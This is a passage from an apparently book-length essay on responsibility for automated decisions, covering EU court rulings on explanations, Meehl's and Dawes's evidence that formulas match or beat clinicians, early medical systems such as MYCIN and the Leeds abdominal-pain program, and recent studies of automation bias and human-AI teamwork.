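Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) that large organisations need explicit records, because people who have never met can't rely on a shared understanding. An airline mechanic who signs for a repair also gives up the freedom to be vague, which makes passengers safer. He agreed that designers could impose categories badly and that users should help to choose them.

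Each was right about a different kind of work. A record of who promised what is valuable when other people depend on the result, but oppressive when a manager uses it to police every casual remark. The Coordinator made commitments easy to trace, which Weizenbaum thought large computer systems had made impossible. But the boss was usually the one who could trace them, and Ben usually had to answer for them.

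### Who has to answer

The law can also require an organisation to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer was a poor credit risk. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the assessment.

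The court said that the explanation has to let the person understand which data the system used and how, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. An agency might do this by saying how different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that it would have accepted him if he had lived at his address for three years instead of one. If he has lived there for four, he can prove it. If an agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose.

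This ruling gives people part of what Weizenbaum said they had lost. They can challenge the facts behind "what the machine says", and they have a named organisation to take the challenge to. It requires less than he did, because the system doesn't have to rest on a theory, so the applicant may learn that his address counted against him without learning why an address should matter.

European law gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by calling the machine's output a recommendation.

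In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made only by AI. How much such a ban protects people depends on what counts as "only". A manager who approves 50 dismissals in ten minutes spends an average of 12 seconds on each. She may satisfy a weakly enforced rule, but she has not decided anything, and she will probably be blamed if a dismissal turns out to be unjust. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

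It would be fairer to hold the manager responsible only if she has the time and information to disagree with the machine and can do so without risking her job. Otherwise, the people who bought the system and set her quota should answer for the decision.

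## How formal decision rules compare with human judges

A manager who can overrule a machine improves the result only if she is usually right when she does. Psychologists had been collecting evidence on this since the 1920s. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, brought it together in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, a person considers the facts and reaches a conclusion in his head. In statistical prediction, somebody puts the facts into a formula or table, which gives the same answer whoever uses it.

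### Counting reasons for and against parole

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928 (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists had also judged the offenders' chances. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a page of long extracts from Meehl's book, gives the results for two of the psychiatrists.

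| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 21 facts | 76% | 69% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They could also leave out cases they called doubtful, while the count covered everybody.

In another study, from 1939, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota students by putting two numbers, their school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, several other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The usual measure of success in such studies is the correlation between predictions and results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For women, the counsellors' correlation was 0.69 and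 the clerk's 0.70. For men, it was 0.35 against 0.45. (Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, though he and Grove later called the men's result significant.)

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared a formula with clinicians, depending on how strict his criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl rescored it as a tie.

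He acknowledged limits to this evidence. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness. Researchers had tested some equations on the same people they had used to fit them, which gave those equations an unfair advantage. Few studies reported each clinician's results separately, so an outstanding clinician could have gone unnoticed.

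Later research answered some of these doubts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. They counted a win for either side only if the gap was about as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. Formulas won in 64 studies, clinicians won in 8, and 64 were ties. Clinicians had more information than the formulas in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made almost no difference, and the eight studies in which they won had nothing obvious in common.

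Grove and Meehl thought a tie between a formula and a clinician should count in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. That is reasonable for a hospital with thousands of similar cases and good records, but somebody has to collect those records first. In nearly half the studies the two tied, so replacing the clinician would have made little difference to accuracy.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl's result should hold when there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and researchers score the predictions by their average accuracy. Under these conditions, someone who wants the best result over a thousand patients should expect a statistical rule to do well, though a doctor may know something decisive about one patient that the rule leaves out.

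Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema every Friday. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, but people think they have found such exceptions more often than they have. In a study of 543 students in Meehl's book, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction and adjusted it tended to make it worse, although the evidence for this was only borderline.

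### Adding two numbers

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found that even a formula with badly chosen weights could beat experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict how highly the faculty would rate 111 psychology graduate students at his university after a few years. He used their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. When Dawes gave all three facts equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

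He also gave the example of two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be meaningless, because test scores are so much larger than grade averages that the grades would hardly count. The first step is to measure how far each number lies above or below average, in units of its usual spread (the standard deviation). Suppose test scores average 650 with a spread of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a spread of 0.25.

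| | Test score | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | +1.33 | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Second applicant | +0.40 | +0.80 | +1.20 |

The rule chooses the second applicant. An expert who reads the files one after another may focus on the test score in some and on the grades in others. He will prefer the first applicant if he focuses on the test score and the second if he focuses on the grades, even though the files are the same.

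This inconsistency can reduce accuracy more than choosing the wrong weights. Suppose test scores and grades are unrelated to each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with later success. Their equal-weight total then has a correlation of (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ √2, or 0.42, with later success.

| How the judge combines the two facts | Correlation with later success |
|---|---|
| Equal weights every time | 0.42 |
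| Double weight on the test score every time | 0.40 |
| Only the test score in a random half of the files, only the grades in the rest | 0.30 |

The second judge uses the wrong weights but loses almost no accuracy. The third gives the two facts equal weight on average, as the rule does, but his predictions are much worse.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several kinds of formula with human judges. One kind copied a judge by using weights calculated from that judge's past decisions. Another weighted each fact at random, but always in the right direction.

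| What people predicted | Judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

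The copies beat the judges in every row, because a copy applies the judge's policy the same way each time. A program that differs from an expert, as Clarkson's did from the trust officer on some shares, may therefore make fewer mistakes than the expert. Fitted weights were clearly best only in the first row, where researchers had records of 861 psychiatric patients. Dawes thought a formula needed 15 or 20 cases for every fact it used before fitted weights would reliably beat equal ones.

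The evidence against the Oregon admissions committee is weaker than the gap between 0.19 and 0.48 suggests. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. The sample also included only admitted students, so it couldn't show whether the committee was good at rejecting applicants who would have done badly.

Dawes argued that people are good at deciding which facts matter and recording them, but bad at combining them. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Doctors described features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' descriptions did. Dreyfus's expert, who notices what matters without following a rule, would still be essential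 under this arrangement, but a formula would combine his observations.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

At Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a formula on patients as they arrived with sudden abdominal pain. Such pain may come from appendicitis, which needs an operation, or from something that will pass by itself. The team programmed a computer with the frequency of each symptom in earlier patients whose diagnosis they knew.

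The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that, of 300 patients, 100 have appendicitis and 200 have pain that will pass. If 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are tender in one spot, then 70 patients with appendicitis and 40 without it will be tender there. A tender patient therefore has a 64 per cent chance of appendicitis. The program repeated this calculation for each symptom and for several diseases.

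De Dombal and colleagues reported the trial in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972). The program's diagnosis was right for 91.8 per cent of the 304 patients, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor to see each patient, a difference of about 37 patients. The trial took place at the hospital where the team had developed the program.

The team then replaced the recorded frequencies with doctors' estimates of how often each symptom occurred, and the program did little better than the doctors. Its advantage had come largely from accurate records.

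A much larger study followed, with 16,737 patients in eight hospitals. In *Computer Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain: A Multicentre Study* (1986), Adams and colleagues reported that the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent and that unnecessary operations fell by almost half. But the doctors had also started to record symptoms on a standard form and to receive reports on their own results, and the researchers mainly compared the doctors' performance with what it had been before these changes. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, may therefore have come from more careful examination. A hospital deciding what to buy would want to know whether the paper form was enough.

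### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules the team had worked out with specialists. Newell and Simon had used sets of such rules, called production systems, to describe human thinking, while MYCIN's rules were meant to give good advice.

A typical MYCIN rule used a bacterium's shape, staining and need for oxygen to identify the group it probably belonged to. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the evidence supported it. If one rule supported a conclusion with a factor of 0.6 and a second with 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984) reports that rounding the factors to a much coarser scale rarely changed the recommended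 drugs, so their exact values mattered little, much as Dawes had found with weights.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues tested the program MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain. Five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same summaries. Eight outside specialists, who did not know which prescriptions came from a computer, then judged them along with the treatment the patients had received.

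| Who prescribed | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 |
| Best of the five specialists | 50 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 |
| Lowest of the five specialists | 34 |
| Medical student | 24 |

Hiding the source prevented judges who distrusted computers from marking MYCIN down for being a computer program. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for cases like these. It does not show that MYCIN was better, since it led by only two ratings out of 80. The judges also disagreed considerably with one another, and nobody established whether MYCIN's prescriptions would have cured patients.

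MYCIN never entered routine use. A doctor had to sit at a terminal connected to a large research computer and type answers to its questions, often for half an hour or more, although the hospital already had much of the information on paper. The program covered only a few kinds of infection. Somebody would have had to revise its rules whenever new drugs appeared or bacteria became resistant, and nobody had settled who would be liable if its advice harmed a patient. The 1979 test measured none of this. A doctor could telephone a specialist and get an almost equally good answer in a few minutes.

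### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

People may also reject a program that is easy to use. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done, using facts from their applications. Participants could earn more for accurate forecasts, and chose whether to rely on their own or a statistical model's. Some first saw how the model performed. Although it made mistakes, it was more accurate than they were. Those who had seen it perform were still much less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat them, and they forgave their own larger errors more easily.

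Dawes had encountered a similar reaction. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it "made obvious errors", although no known judge did better with the same data. Obvious errors are easy to remember, and few clinicians keep a record of their own mistakes.

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments can do little damage, so an organisation might gain accuracy by allowing them. People don't always distrust algorithms to begin with. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, though experts gave it less.

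Automation bias is the opposite mistake, in which people accept a machine's bad advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
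|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital that responded to algorithm aversion by telling staff to trust the machine would probably make these errors more common. Staff need to know when the machine tends to fail, which is harder to teach than general trust or suspicion.

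### Why two judges can be worse than one

Suppose a program correctly judges whether an X-ray shows a disease in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor working alone does so in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 72 and both wrong on 2. They will disagree on the other 26, and the program will be right on 18 of these. If the doctor can't tell which of them is right and sides with the program half the time, she will get 72 + 13 = 85 correct, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the program would do alone. To beat the program, she has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements.

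*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions and did better on creating content. They also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI.

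The average covers very different tasks, and most of these experiments predate today's language models. Later trials have tested people using such models. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases with no single right answer. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only their usual resources, but not significantly higher than GPT-4 alone.

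Members of the public gained much less. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. Many left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion in the reply, problems that a test of the model alone would not have shown.

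Wrong advice can mislead even trained users. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan access to a model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, some of the recommendations contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the others scored about 85 per cent. The study was small, but all the doctors had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output.

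Two studies of real patients are more encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues followed 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on a language model checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. But patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

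The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 with ordinary screening. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

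The designers of both systems decided in advance what the machine would do and when a person would step in. Doctors would have had to stop work to consult MYCIN, while the Nairobi tool alerted clinicians only if it found a problem. Developers have since replaced the language models in all these trials with stronger ones. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found continues, routinely overruling stronger models will do more harm, and human review will be most useful where the reviewer has information the model lacks.

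### Accurate about what

Dawes thought formulas were ethically better as well as more accurate, and wrote that using a less accurate method because it feels kinder was "cheating the people we serve". He once overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that it couldn't, and that an interview would not have helped. A grade average summarises more than three years of work, while an interview lasts half an hour. Admitting one applicant for a special talent also means rejecting someone with a higher score, whose talents nobody has looked for.

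Dawes's argument is strong if everyone agrees on what to predict. The Oregon formula predicted what professors would think of their students a few years later. He admitted he would rather have predicted something like long-term professional fulfilment, but nobody could define it properly or wait twenty years to measure it. If the professors undervalued a certain kind of student, a more accurate formula would reproduce their mistake more reliably.

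In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious flaw in a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program accurately predicted each patient's future medical costs, which served as a substitute for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen automatically for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Researchers who compared the program with doctors at forecasting costs would have judged it a success. Wiener's factory owner had the same problem when he used output as a substitute for profit.

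Some facts may also be unacceptable grounds for a decision, however well they predict. Burgess counted 21 facts, including the nationality of the offender's father. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a parole board would lose by leaving that fact out, but that doesn't settle whether a man should stay in prison partly because of where his father came from. Weizenbaum made the same kind of objection to computer judges.

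Dawes described one way to keep such questions apart from the technical ones. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their bullets with a type that critics said would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in their own ballistics experts. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers to say only what a bullet should do. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each goal. The policymakers could not agree on how much each goal should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They arrived at a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

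Denver was lucky that there was a safer bullet that was no worse at stopping attackers. Otherwise, the equal weights would have determined how much risk to bystanders to accept for an officer's safety, and the researchers had chosen those weights only because nobody could agree on others. The ballistics experts could not have said whether that was the right tradeoff. The council would have had to decide, and answer to the people of Denver for the result.
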